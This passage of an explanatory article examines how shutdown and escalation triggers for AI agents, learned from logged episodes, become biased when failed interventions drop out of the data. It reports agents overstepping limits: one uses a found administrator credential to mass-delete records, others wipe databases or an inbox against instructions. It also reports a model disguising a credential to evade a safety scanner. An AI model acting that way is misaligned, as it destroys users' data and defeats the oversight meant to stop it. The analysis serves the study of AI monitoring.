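# Selection bias in shutdown and escalation triggers learned from logged episodes

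## How a safety trigger is learned from past episodes

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task over many steps, calling tools, reading the results and choosing what to do next. A safety trigger is a rule that monitors an agent's run and starts a safety action when some condition holds. The action may be a shutdown, which stops the run, or an escalation, which passes the decision to a human or a stronger check. Developers can write the condition by hand, or train a model on records of earlier runs and use its output as the condition.

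If the records leave out runs in which stopping or escalating failed, the safety action will look more effective in the data than it is, and a trigger trained on them may fire too late or in the wrong cases. Nobody appears to have measured this bias in a deployed AI shutdown trigger. The evidence is indirect and comes from research on monitors for language-model agents, and from robotics, fusion research, medicine and statistics.

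Developers use monitoring of this general kind. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that reviews the whole course of a long-running model's work. It can pause the session and alerts the user, who may let the model continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI does not say whether it trained the monitor on past runs.

### One run, from log to trigger

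In an invented example, a furniture-rental firm asks an agent to remove duplicate customer records from its production database, the live one the business uses. The log below shows each step and the risk score a trained monitor might give it.

| Step | What the log records | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent reads the request | 0.03 |
| 2 | Connects to the production database with its own credential | 0.05 |
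| 3 | Finds 1,900 duplicate records | 0.04 |
| 4 | Tries to delete them; the database refuses for lack of permission | 0.15 |
| 5 | Searches the server and finds an administrator's credential | 0.48 |
| 6 | Logs in as administrator | 0.71 |
| 7 | Sends a delete command that also matches every customer without an email address | 0.93 |
| 8 | Database confirms that 31,000 records are gone | 0.99 |

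Something similar happened in April 2026. A coding agent at PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental businesses, ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. Jacobs reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* that the agent had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. It wiped the production data and the backups on the same volume.

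A complete run recorded in this way is an episode. Once it is over, a person or an automatic check gives it an outcome label, here "harm". The developers then cut the episode into partial runs (step 1 alone, steps 1 and 2, steps 1 to 3 and so on), and each becomes a training example. In the simplest scheme, every partial run gets the label of the whole episode, so even step 1 is labelled "harm", although reading a request harms nobody. The score for that opening still ends up low because thousands of harmless episodes begin the same way. Partial runs that include step 6 score higher because few harmless episodes contain that step.

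The trained model gives each new partial run a score between 0 and 1. Developers then need a threshold at which the trigger fires. One way to choose it is to allow no more than, say, one in ten past runs that ended well to set off an alarm. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) use this limit for a similar monitor in *PrefixGuard*. If the threshold comes out at 0.6, the trigger fires at step 6, one step before the destructive command.

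A shutdown stops the agent at step 6, and the firm loses whatever useful work remained. An escalation alerts the engineer on duty, who can check the log and let the run continue if the administrator's login was legitimate, but it depends on that engineer. OpenAI's monitor combines the two by pausing the agent and then escalating.

A hand-written trigger for the same firm might be "ask for approval before any deletion of more than 1,000 records". OpenAI describes such controls as common, with the system blocking disallowed actions and asking the user about sensitive ones. A hand-written rule can be badly wrong, but missing log entries can distort it only through its writer's memory, whereas a learned trigger has no source except the log.

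### Harm, intervention and the outcome nobody saw

An intervention is any action that changes how a run continues, whether it is a shutdown, an escalation, or a correction given to the agent.

- *x* is the situation: everything the log shows up to the current step.
- *Y* = 1 means that harm occurred, and *Y* = 0 that it did not.
- *A* = 1 means that an intervention took place, whether or not it worked.
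- *S* = 1 means that the episode stayed in the training data.
- *h*₀(*x*) is the probability of harm in situation *x* without intervention.
- *h*₁(*x*) is the probability of harm in the same situation with intervention.

The last two describe the same situation under two choices, and any single episode shows the result of only one. The other result is the counterfactual outcome. A driver who hears of a traffic jam, leaves the motorway and arrives twenty minutes late knows how long the back roads took. She can only estimate how long the motorway would have taken that morning, perhaps from drivers who stayed on it.

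An experimenter can sometimes run a software agent on the same task twice, with and without an intervention, which isn't possible with a driver. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) does this for agents working from out-of-date observations. It compares 65 tasks with and without a recovery step that refreshes what the agent sees, using runs that match up to the point of recovery. The refresh raised the success rate by 13.85 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.62 to 23.08). Ten tasks succeeded only with the refresh. A gain of 13.85 points on 65 tasks is nine tasks, so the refresh must also have caused one task to fail that would otherwise have succeeded. A log of only refreshed runs would show that task as an ordinary failure.

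### Predicting harm and predicting benefit

A model trained on runs that nobody interrupted estimates *h*₀, the chance of harm without intervention, but the benefit of intervening is *h*₀(*x*) − *h*₁(*x*), the amount by which the intervention lowers that chance. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction for decisions about people, such as who gets housing support or supervised release before trial. It contrasts a policy that acts on baseline risk with one that acts on the expected effect of the intervention. The second is the right one when the aim is the best average outcome.

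In the database run, the risk of harm and the benefit of a shutdown differ widely at step 7. If the scores in the table are correct values of *h*₀, the chance of harm without intervention at step 6 is 0.71, and a shutdown might reduce it to 0.05, a benefit of 0.66. By step 7 the delete command has already been sent. The chance of harm is higher (0.93), but a shutdown might only reduce it to 0.90, a benefit of 0.03. If a developer raises the threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 to reduce false alarms, the trigger will fire at step 7 instead of step 6. Its predictions of harm will be right more often, but it will prevent almost none of that harm.

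Benefit can also be negative. Suppose another agent is halfway through moving account balances from one table to another, with a 10% chance of harm if it finishes undisturbed. Stopping it then could leave some balances in both tables and others in neither, and raise the chance of harm to 30%.

A harm score can still be useful. If shutdown is about equally effective in every situation, it helps most in the riskiest ones, so ranking by *h*₀ works. Liu and colleagues argue that how much benefit a risk-based policy gives up depends on how baseline risk and effectiveness are related, and that this relationship has to be checked. Shutdown can be expected to become less effective as risk rises, because risk tends to climb as harm gets close and less time remains to prevent it.

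Even an agent's visible mistake is weak evidence that it needs help. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs of agents that operate websites and desktop software, and found that the agents resolved 725 of them without outside help. Half of the timed recoveries took no more than two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, so a correction could easily arrive after the agent had already recovered. The study included no interventions, so if we treat an unresolved error as harm, we can use its data to estimate *h*₀ but not *h*₁.

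Experiments that intervene in runs confirm that predicting failure accurately does not guarantee that intervening will help. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) report on a monitor that separated failing from successful runs very well but whose interventions cut one agent's success rate by 26 percentage points.

### Three sources of training episodes

Where the episodes come from decides which of the two probabilities a model can learn.

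Runs with no intervention show what happens when the agent carries on, so they are good data for estimating *h*₀, at least for the agent that produced them. Agents differ considerably in how often they recover from errors. Duan and colleagues compared three desktop agents. On tasks where all three made errors, the one built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 43.8% of its errors and the one built on the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 64.4%. A trigger trained on the older agent's log would probably interrupt the newer one too often. Since nobody intervened in these runs, the log can't be missing failed interventions, but it also provides no data for estimating *h*₁.

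Most organisations that already have safeguards will also hold a second kind of record, in which an older trigger or a human sometimes intervened. These logs carry information about *h*₁, but it is mixed with information about *h*₀. Suppose an older rule shut down nine in ten of the runs that reached step 6. Harm followed in 5% of the runs it stopped and in 71% of the rest, so the overall rate of harm at that step was about 12% (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.71). A model trained on the pooled log, with no record of the interventions, would score the administrator's login as fairly safe, when it was safe only because the old rule stopped most of those runs. Liu and colleagues warn that a pooled estimate like this becomes unreliable when interventions no longer follow the past pattern, whereas separate estimates of *h*₀ and *h*₁ can remain valid.

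Separating the two requires overlap, meaning that similar situations sometimes received the intervention and sometimes did not. If the old rule had stopped every run at step 6, the log would contain no evidence of what happens there without a shutdown. Statisticians call this problem selective labels. The log must also contain the information that guided the decision to intervene. Suppose an engineer stopped certain runs because a colleague had phoned to say that the backups were broken. If the log omits the call, those runs were more dangerous than they appear in it, and comparing them with the others will make stopping seem less useful than it was.

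Simulated runs, including replays of real ones, avoid some of this selection bias because the developer chooses when to intervene and can compare intervening with not intervening from the same starting point. But the simulation may not behave like the real system, especially after the intervention. For example, if the shutdown command always works in the simulator, the simulated runs will include no failed shutdowns. OpenAI tested its new safeguards by replaying a small set of environments in which its model had earlier misbehaved. It notes that the model might not repeat the same actions, partly because of chance and partly because the environments were imperfectly reconstructed.

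### When an intervention fails

A failed intervention is an action that a person or system attempted and that was followed by the harm (*A* = 1 and *Y* = 1). This includes actions that could not prevent the harm and actions that caused it, such as stopping the transfer of balances halfway.

The shutdown comes too late, at step 7 or 8. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reports the PocketOS founder's account that the deletion took nine seconds and that the agent didn't ask for confirmation. If a monitor had noticed the deletion within the first second and paged an engineer, the engineer would very likely have responded too late, and the log would have recorded a failed escalation.

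An agent may keep going after someone orders it to stop. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, had told her OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting, but it deleted her inbox anyway (Goldman, 2026). PC Gamer's *I had to run to my Mac mini* quotes her post saying that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

A trigger can block one step without preventing the harm, because the agent may reach the same end another way. In one of OpenAI's examples, a scanner blocked a model's attempt to use a credential. The model then disguised the credential and continued, stating in its reasoning that it was doing this to get around the scanner. If the log records only the blocked action, each block in such a run looks like a success.

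Harm can still follow an escalation if the human does not act or chooses wrongly, so *h*₁ for an escalation depends on how that person responds. If the engineer at the rental firm answers in time on seven occasions out of ten and always stops the run when she does, the chance of harm after an escalation at step 6 is about 25% (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.71), against 5% for an immediate shutdown. Real response rates can be poor. Liu and colleagues mention a hospital warning system that missed 67% of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, yet raised alerts on 18% of all patients, enough to cause alert fatigue among staff. They also describe a pilot in which caseworkers largely ignored a tool's recommendations for jobseekers.

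A model could learn the limits of its own safety action from these episodes, but they are easy to lose. Selection bias is the error that arises when the chance that a case enters the data depends on what is being studied. Suppose a shop puts a feedback card in every parcel, asking whether the parcel arrived. If 100 of 1,000 parcels go missing, their cards go missing too, so every card that comes back will say the parcel arrived. Sending out ten times as many cards would not fix this.

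For a trigger, the corresponding quantity is the retention probability, the chance that an episode of a given kind stays in the training data. Write *s*₁ for the retention probability of failed interventions and *s*₀ for that of successful ones:

*s*₁ = P(*S* = 1 | *A* = 1, *Y* = 1) and *s*₀ = P(*S* = 1 | *A* = 1, *Y* = 0).

If a developer keeps a random half of the successful interventions and a random half of the failed ones, the log is smaller but the share of interventions that failed stays about right. Keeping nine in ten of the successes but only three in ten of the failures makes shutdown look safer in the log than it was in the actual runs.

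## How failed interventions disappear from the training data

A failed intervention can go missing at five points before it reaches the training data. The log may end at the stop command. Engineers may file the case as an incident. A curation rule, which selects episodes good enough to train on, may reject it. The labelling scheme may have no label that fits it. Finally, the developers may generate episodes in a simulator where stopping always works. Research papers document exclusions through curation rules and labels, though none of them studies a deployed shutdown trigger. The other three points are inferences from how logging, incident handling and simulation usually work.

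### The log ends at the stop command

In the furniture-rental example, suppose the trigger fires at step 7, just after the agent has sent the delete command. The shutdown ends the agent's program, and the recorder inside that program closes the log file. A few seconds later, the database finishes deleting 31,000 records and sends its confirmation, but the agent and its recorder are no longer running, so the log has no step 8.

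The label depends on how the developers check outcomes. If they check only the log, they will find no confirmed deletion and label the run harmless. A failed shutdown then counts as a successful one, which is worse than losing the run. If they checked more carefully, they would find that the outcome is unknown and probably discard the run. Statisticians call such a record censored. If a patient in a drug trial moves abroad after six months, her doctors know only that she was alive at six months, and counting her as cured would make the drug look more effective than it is.

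Suppose the firm's trigger has shut down 1,000 runs and harm followed in 200 of them, a failure rate of 20%. If 60 of the 200 harms took effect only after the log closed, and the check labelled those runs harmless, the logged failure rate will be 140 in 1,000, or 14%.

The log of an escalation can omit the outcome in the same way. The agent's log shows that the system paged an engineer, but what she did next is recorded in a chat channel or on the database's own console.

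Closing the log at shutdown is natural because the recorder's job is to capture the agent's steps, and shutdown ends them. Watching for later harm costs money, and someone has to decide which systems to watch and for how long. Corrections mostly avoid this problem because the agent keeps running and its log continues.

### The case becomes an incident

A failed shutdown that destroys 31,000 records will start an investigation. Engineers move the log into an incident file, and lawyers may restrict access to it because it contains customers' names and an administrator's credential. The program that assembles the training data reads only the ordinary store of runs, where the logs of successful shutdowns remain because nobody had a reason to move them. If 90 of the 140 recorded failures leave the store this way, 50 failures remain among 910 shutdowns, and the apparent failure rate drops from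 14% to 5.5%.

The reasons for restricting such files are good ones, but the most harmful failures are also the most likely to end up in them.

Incident handling can also leave failed interventions overrepresented in the data. Some companies delete routine logs after a few weeks but keep incident files for years. A trigger trained on the remaining records would then underestimate the value of shutdown. The direction of the bias depends on the company's retention rules and on whether the training program reads the incident files.

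### What counts as a decisive error

The clearest documented exclusions come from AFTraj-2K, a research dataset. *AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used it to train a monitor for teams of language-model agents that solve maths problems, write code and answer questions by searching the web. After every step, the monitor reads the run so far and either lets it continue or raises an alarm, which halts the run and names the faulty step and the agent responsible. The dataset contains 1,158 safe runs and 1,114 unsafe ones.

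The label of each unsafe run gives the position of its decisive error. This is the earliest step *k* at which some correct replacement for the agent's turn, followed by some continuation that the agents could produce, leads to success:

*k*\* = min { *k* : some correct turn at step *k*, with some reachable continuation, ends in success }.

The definition requires only one successful continuation, however rare success is. For example, two runs could both go wrong at step 6. If someone corrects that step and lets the agents finish, they might succeed 95% of the time in the first run but only 5% of the time in the second, where the rest of the task is much harder for them. Step 6 can satisfy the definition in both runs. Yet if we treat failing the task as the harm, *h*₁ (the chance of harm after the intervention) is 5% in the first run and 95% in the second. Even a direct test could miss this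 difference, because twenty reruns of the second case would produce at least one success about 64% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues describe a correction at the decisive step as both necessary and sufficient to save the run. The formula doesn't guarantee that the correction is sufficient, unless saving a run means only making success possible.

Even a perfectly accurate label would describe a different intervention from the one the monitor carries out. The label concerns replacing a wrong turn with a right one, but the monitor's alarm halts the run. Halting may prevent further damage, but it does not solve the maths problem.

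### How AFTraj-2K selects its runs

Zhang and colleagues collected runs from agents built on GPT-5.4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, and divided them by whether the final answer was right.

A successful run had to pass three tests to count as safe. Its answer had to match the reference strictly. It could contain no tool errors, empty answers or forced early endings. A larger model, GPT-5.4, also had to judge that every turn served the stated goal. The tests were strict because a run can end well when one agent repairs another's mistake, and counting such runs as safe would teach the monitor to let mistakes pass.

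Most of the unsafe runs began as safe ones. The researchers chose a step and replaced it with a faulty one, such as an arithmetic slip or a misread test result. In short maths and coding runs they rewrote the turn in the transcript, and in tool-using runs they restarted the agents from the fault and recorded what followed. They discarded a run if it still succeeded, because the fault had not been decisive, or if the chosen turn had not really changed. Every injected fault in the dataset therefore has a known position and belongs to a run that failed.

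For runs that failed on their own, somebody had to find the error. Five calls to GPT-5.4 proposed candidate steps, with the whole run and the correct answer in view. Three more calls checked each candidate against four questions:

- Does the step exist?
- Does it contain a substantive error?
- Did that error cause the failure?
- Is it the earliest such error?

A run entered the dataset only if at least two of the three checks returned yes on all four questions for the same step. Zhang and colleagues wanted a stricter procedure than a single majority vote, which is reasonable when a wrong label would teach the monitor to raise an alarm at the wrong step. But all eight calls went to the same model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent judges.

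These rules tend to leave out four kinds of run:

| Kind of run | Why it is missing | What it would have shown |
|---|---|---|
| An agent makes a mistake and another repairs it | Fails the tests for safe runs if the judge or the error check notices the mistake | Some mistakes need no intervention |
| The agents recover from an injected fault | Rejected because the run succeeded | The same |
| Many small errors add up to a failure | The checks may not agree on one decisive step | One correction may not be enough |
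| The task is too hard for the agents, or a tool is broken | No candidate step may pass as the cause | A correction may not help at all |

Because these recoveries are missing from the training data, intervention looks more necessary than it is. They can be common, since the agents that Duan and colleagues studied resolved about half of their errors without help.

The missing failures in the last two rows are closer to failed interventions, but they do not strictly qualify because nobody stopped or corrected any run in AFTraj-2K. A correction would probably not have prevented them, so their *h*₁ is high, and the rules tend to exclude them for that reason.

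Looser checks would not have solved this, because the scheme labels every run either as safe or as having a decisive step and a responsible agent. A failed run that no single correction could have saved fits neither label. A third label, for failures without a correctable step, would have covered it.

### Corrections that nobody tried

When an unsafe run was made by injecting a fault, the original safe run serves as the corrected version, so there is one recorded case of the correction working. Natural failures have no such record, because GPT-5.4 only judged from the transcript that a correction would have helped, and nobody replaced the turn and ran the agents again. The instructions were to propose errors whose correction "would likely prevent the failure". This condition is stronger than the formal definition, but judging whether an error meets it is still a prediction made with knowledge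 of how the run ended. Paired runs, with and without the correction, could test that prediction.

All 247 unsafe coding runs and 333 of the 397 unsafe maths runs come from injected faults, while 322 of the 470 unsafe runs in the remaining domain are natural failures. In total, about 390 of the 1,114 unsafe runs, or roughly a third, are natural failures. The dataset contains no direct evidence that any correction works for these runs.

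Zhang and colleagues report that a final check of safe runs rejected 50 of 411 coding runs, because the agent responsible for testing had never run the tests itself, and one of 396 maths runs. They don't report how many injected faults the agents recovered from, or how many natural failures the checks rejected after finding no decisive step. The 390 or so natural failures that remain would be close to a full set if the checks rejected 40, but only about one in six of the total if they rejected 2,000.

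The evaluation has similar gaps. On held-out runs from AFTraj-2K, the monitor raised a false alarm in 4 of 169 safe runs (2.4%) and identified the exact decisive step in 59.5% of unsafe ones. Three of the four false alarms came in maths runs where an agent checking an answer first rejected it and then corrected itself. The criteria for safe runs are meant to exclude runs in which somebody repaired an earlier mistake, so false alarms like these would probably be more common in unfiltered use. Zhang and colleagues also tested the monitor on Who&When, a public benchmark from other researchers, but it contains only failed runs with a verified decisive error.

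Most of these choices are defensible for a monitor that locates errors, since a run without a clear error has nothing to locate. The experiments measure where in a run the monitor raises an alarm. They do not test the effect of halting or correcting the run at that point, so a developer cannot learn from them how often acting on the alarm would help.

### Counting only runs with one intervention

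*Wink* (Nanda, Maddila and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that acts on its alarms. Every few steps, a language model reads what a coding agent has done so far. If the agent is ignoring its instructions, repeating itself or repeatedly misusing a tool, the system adds a written correction to what the agent reads next. The run then continues, so researchers can check the log to see whether the correction worked.

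During a 15-day trial, the researchers collected 10,554 runs in which Wink intervened at least once. Another language model read the 15 steps after an intervention and marked the agent as recovered if the misbehaviour had stopped and the agent was clearly making progress. The agent recovered in 4,723 (90.93%) of the 5,194 runs with exactly one intervention. The paper's abstract says Wink resolves 90% of the misbehaviours "that require a single intervention".

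The number of interventions a run requires is known only after it ends. If the first correction fails and the agent keeps repeating itself, Wink will usually detect the repetition and intervene again, and the run will no longer count as a single-intervention run. A failed first correction stays in that group only if Wink misses the repetition or the run ends before Wink intervenes again. The success rate for single-intervention runs therefore leaves out most first corrections that failed.

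In the 5,360 runs with several interventions, the recovery rate was 79.07%. Not all of these runs began with a failed correction, because a new, different misbehaviour also triggers an intervention. Nanda and colleagues do not separate the two cases, so the success rate of first interventions is very uncertain. First interventions worked in 45% of all 10,554 runs if every first attempt in this group failed, and in 96% if every one succeeded.

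The results for each type of misbehaviour show how much the grouping can matter. The last column pools the two groups.

| Misbehaviour | One intervention: runs | Recovered | Several interventions: runs | Recovered | Recovered, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning problems (loops) | 963 | 94.3% | 2,414 | 73.8% | 79.6% |
| Tool-call failures | 2,604 | 91.6% | 1,531 | 87.9% | 90.3% |
| Departures from instructions | 1,627 | 87.8% | 1,415 | 78.5% | 83.5% |
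| All | 5,194 | 90.9% | 5,360 | 79.1% | 84.9% |

Loops have the highest recovery rate among runs with one intervention, but the lowest when those runs are pooled with runs that had several. We would expect this if runs where the first intervention failed were moving into the group with several. Wink should easily detect an agent that is still looping, because it repeats the same action. Nanda and colleagues suggest instead that runs with several interventions involve more complex tasks. Both explanations could be true, and these numbers aren't enough to distinguish them.

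The judging model also makes errors. Nanda and colleagues call their recovery rates conservative because the judge counted unclear cases as not recovered. But when they checked a few dozen of its verdicts by hand, its precision was 85.71%, so about one in seven of the runs it marked as recovered had not recovered.

### What the control groups add

Even a correct recovery rate would include agents that would have recovered without intervention. Nanda and colleagues noticed that some corrections arrived after the agent had fixed its own mistake. They needed runs without Wink to measure its effect.

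One experiment applied corrections in a random part of the traffic and only detected misbehaviour in another. Misbehaviour was found in 18.61% of checks with detection alone and 15.14% with corrections, a reduction of a little under a fifth.

In the 15-day trial, half the traffic was randomly assigned to use Wink. With Wink, 5.07% of tool calls failed, compared with 5.29% without it, a relative reduction of 4.2%. Engineers also had to step in 4.2% less often per session.

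A 91% recovery rate and a 4% reduction in failed tool calls are compatible because the 4% figure covers all sessions, including the many in which Wink never intervened. The 4% figure better measures Wink's overall effect, because both groups in that comparison include every run, regardless of how many interventions it took or whether they worked.

Nanda and colleagues sensibly separated the groups to study different kinds of failure, and they published the results for both. But a developer who reused only the single-intervention runs as examples of how corrections turn out would have a dataset missing many of the failed first attempts.

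Their analysis of unsuccessful runs suggests which failures such a dataset would be missing. In 37% of the cases they examined, the agent ignored the correction. In 22% it ended the task too early, and in 19% a tool or the programming environment broke. The rest were mostly difficult merge conflicts, where two sets of edits to the same code clash, and cases where the agent misjudged its own state. A trigger meant to choose between correcting an agent and stopping it would need examples of agents that ignore corrections.

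### Robot alarms set on successful runs

Robotics researchers sometimes set an alarm's threshold without using any failures. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for a surgical robot that performs tasks such as picking up a needle. A model learns from successful demonstrations how the camera image normally changes as the robot moves, then scores how unusual each new image is.

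For each task, the researchers set the threshold at the highest score reached in any of 19 further successful runs. If the next successful run is statistically like the others, its highest score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20, so the chance that it ranks first and sets off a false alarm is at most one in twenty.

This approach is useful because robot failures are scarce and the researchers do not have to guess what future failures will look like. In their tests, the detector, using a camera on the robot's wrist, caught 95.6% of 320 failed runs and raised false alarms in 2.5% of 80 successful ones.

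However, a failure counted as caught if the alarm came at any time after the failure began. The average delay was about one second, but 3.4 seconds when the object started in an unusual position. One second may be enough to stop a robot that is pulling on tissue, but it won't prevent a needle from falling. The threshold doesn't reflect this difference because it depends only on runs in which nothing went wrong. The researchers state that their system does not cover recovery from failure.

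Adding failures to the training data does not necessarily change this. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) trains a robot monitor on both successful and failed runs. In a failed run, the risk the monitor learns to predict rises steadily from 0 at the first frame to 1 at the last. But *ReAP* still sets the alarm thresholds on successful runs alone, so the failures affect only the scores. The failed runs also show only what happens when the robot carries on, so they are evidence about *h*₀, the chance of failure without intervention.

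### Fusion databases and intentional disruptions

Fusion researchers have trained shutdown triggers on logged experiments for years. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that confines very hot plasma with magnetic fields. Sometimes the plasma suddenly collapses, which is called a disruption, and its energy can damage the machine within tens of milliseconds. *An application of survival analysis to disruption prediction via Random Forests* (Tinguely, Montes and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual last resort, called mitigation, in which the control system injects a large amount of gas or a shattered pellet to end the plasma in a less damaging way. A disruption predictor that triggers mitigation is therefore a shutdown trigger.

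Zhu, Rea and colleagues (2020), in *Hybrid deep learning architecture for general disruption prediction across tokamaks*, trained a predictor on data from three tokamaks. Their databases include all types of disruption "except for intentional ones". They give no reason where they describe the data, but a likely reason is that measurements before an intentional disruption would reflect the experimenter's actions, and a predictor that learned from them could miss natural warning signs. However, the exclusion may also remove evidence of when mitigation fails, because researchers may need to provoke disruptions to test a mitigation system.

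It is also unclear how the databases label a discharge (one run of the machine) that ended in mitigation. Zhu and colleagues do not say in their description of the data. The general scheme that Tinguely and colleagues describe has only two classes. All data from discharges without a disruption are "non-disruptive", and data from shortly before a disruption are "disruptive". A mitigated discharge could end up in three places:

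- If it counts as non-disruptive, the training data treat a plasma on the edge of collapse as safe.
- If it counts as disruptive, successful and failed mitigation get the same label.
- If the researchers leave it out as intentional, both outcomes disappear.

Whichever applies, a model trained on those labels cannot learn how often mitigation works.

Fusion researchers do account for one kind of failed intervention, which is intervening too late. Tinguely and colleagues note that analysts often exclude the last moments before a disruption, because an alarm at that point would leave no time to act. Zhu and colleagues assess their predictor 50 milliseconds before the disruption, which they take as the minimum warning that future mitigation systems will need. The data do not contain the time an intervention needs, so in both cases the researchers supply it by hand.

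Some disruptions also develop too quickly for a shutdown to prevent them. On Alcator C-Mod, one of the three machines, about 40% of the sequences recorded just before a disruption looked much like normal operation. Most of these sequences came from collapses that take a few tens of milliseconds at most, so even a predictor that recognised the start of a collapse would often miss the deadline.

A developer of a trigger for AI agents could set a similar deadline. For the furniture-rental firm, it would be the moment before the agent sends the delete command. But this is harder than in fusion, where researchers have a fairly good idea from plasma physics of how much time they have, because an AI agent with many tools can cause harm in many ways, each with its own deadline.

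### Simulators in which stopping always works

A developer who lacks data on real shutdowns can simulate them. In the simplest simulator, the program receives the stop command, ends the run and immediately checks the outcome. The database has no queue of unfinished commands, the stop signal arrives without delay, and the agent has started no other process that could keep running after it stops. A simulated escalation can be just as idealised, with an engineer who answers immediately and always chooses correctly.

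Developers build simulators this way because they usually want to test the agent, and an instant stop keeps the runs fast and easy to repeat. But when the same runs become training data for a trigger, they dilute the few failures left in the real log. If the furniture-rental firm adds 9,090 simulated shutdowns to the 910 real ones in its log, it will have 50 failures in 10,000 shutdowns. The apparent failure rate will be 0.5%, when in reality one shutdown in five failed.

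For tool-using tasks, Zhang and colleagues restarted the actual agents after inserting a fault and recorded what followed. A developer could build a more realistic simulation by inserting a stop command instead, using a copy of the real database and realistic delays, and continuing to record after the agent has stopped.

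## What the missing cases do to the trigger

When failed interventions are missing from the log, a trigger learned from it can act too late, act too often, or be unaffected, depending on the alternatives to intervening now. To tell these cases apart, we need a rule for when an intervention is worth making.

### When an intervention is worth its cost

Let *L* be the loss if harm occurs and *C* the cost of intervening, such as the useful work that a shutdown throws away. Without an intervention, the expected loss in situation *x* is *L* × *h*₀(*x*). With one, it is *C* + *L* × *h*₁(*x*), because the firm pays the cost every time and some chance of harm remains. Intervening is cheaper when *C* + *L* × *h*₁(*x*) is less than *L* × *h*₀(*x*), which rearranges to

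*L*(*h*₀(*x*) − *h*₁(*x*)) > *C*.

If harm counts as a loss of 100 and intervening as a loss of 5, an intervention is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of harm by more than 5 percentage points. In the furniture-rental example, a shutdown is worthwhile at step 6, where it lowers the chance of harm by 66 points, but not at step 7, where it lowers it by only 3.

Researchers who study business processes use a similar rule. *Fire Now, Fire Later* (Fahrenkrog-Petersen, Tax and colleagues, 2019) describes alarms that prompt staff to intervene when a case, such as a loan application, seems likely to end badly. In its model, a case that would end badly costs *c*ₒᵤₜ without an alarm and *c*ᵢₙ + (1 − *eff*) × *c*ₒᵤₜ with one, where *eff* is the share of the loss that the intervention prevents. If we set *L* = *c*ₒᵤₜ, *C* = *c*ᵢₙ and *h*₁ = (1 − *eff*) × *h*₀, we get the rule above. The model also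 has an optional cost for intervening in a case that would have ended well.

*Alarm-Based Prescriptive Process Monitoring* (2018), an earlier version of this work, notes that effectiveness tends to fall as a case goes on. For example, some people keep receiving unemployment benefits from UWV, the Dutch agency that pays them, after they find a job. UWV cannot always recover what it has already paid, so a late investigation saves less than an early one.

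Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues set the effectiveness of an intervention by hand. If a trigger instead learns it from past interventions, the estimate depends on which of those interventions are still in the log.

### The failure rate in a filtered log

Suppose a trigger intervenes many times in the same situation. A share *h*₁ of these interventions fail and a share 1 − *h*₁ succeed. The log keeps a share *s*₁ of the failures and *s*₀ of the successes. The harm rate after intervention that a developer finds in the log is therefore

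*h*₁*s*₁ / (*h*₁*s*₁ + (1 − *h*₁)*s*₀).

Suppose 20% of interventions fail, and the log keeps 30% of failures (*s*₁) and 90% of successes (*s*₀). The logged failure rate is then 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.72), or 7.7%. If *s*₁ equals *s*₀, the two cancel and the logged rate is correct. If *s*₁ is zero, the logged rate is zero whether the true rate is 1% or 99%.

In *When is Undersampling Effective in Unbalanced Classification Tasks?*, Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi derive the same formula for undersampling. An analyst training a fraud detector, for example, may discard most of the legitimate transactions so that the few fraudulent ones carry more weight. The detector then overestimates the risk of fraud because the missing cases are harmless. A log that is missing failed interventions has the opposite effect and leads the trigger to underestimate risk.

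The distortion is simplest in terms of odds, the chance of failure divided by the chance of success. Filtering multiplies the odds by *s*₁/*s*₀, whatever they were before. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, express this as a constant shift in the logarithm of the odds. In percentage points, however, the error varies a great deal:

| True failure rate | Logged rate if failures are kept a third as often as successes | A tenth as often | Never |
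|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.7% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 20% | 7.7% | 2.4% | 0% |
| 50% | 25.0% | 9.1% | 0% |
| 90% | 75.0% | 47.4% | 0% |

When the log keeps failures a third as often as successes, the failure rate of an intervention that fails 5% of the time looks about 3 percentage points lower than it is, and the rate of one that fails half the time looks 25 points lower.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues point out that the formula preserves order: if retention depends only on the outcome, and the log keeps at least some failures, situations with a higher true failure rate also have a higher logged one. That is enough for a fraud detector that only ranks transactions by risk, but a trigger depends on the difference between *h*₀ and *h*₁, and filtering can change the order of these differences. Suppose intervening lowers the chance of harm from 30% to 5% in one situation and from 90% to 80% in another.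 The true benefits are 25 and 10 points. In a log that keeps a third of the failures and all the successes, they appear to be about 11 and 18 points, so the less useful intervention looks better.

Whether an episode stays in the log may also depend on more than its outcome. If the worst failures are the most likely to be moved to a restricted incident file, even the order of the logged failure rates can be wrong.

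A developer who knows the retention rates *s*₁ and *s*₀ can invert the formula to recover *h*₁. Analysts who undersample know these rates because they chose them, but a firm that lost its failures by accident usually doesn't. If *s*₁ is zero, the formula can't be inverted, although it may still be possible to put bounds on the missing outcomes.

### Stopping early or late: 1,000 episodes

In another invented example, a firm's agents manage its cloud servers. In 1,000 episodes, an agent shows an early warning sign by listing servers that belong to other projects. If nobody intervenes, 100 of these episodes will end in harm. In 150 of the 1,000, the agent goes on to show a late sign by connecting to one of those servers. These 150 include 90 of the 100 harmful episodes.

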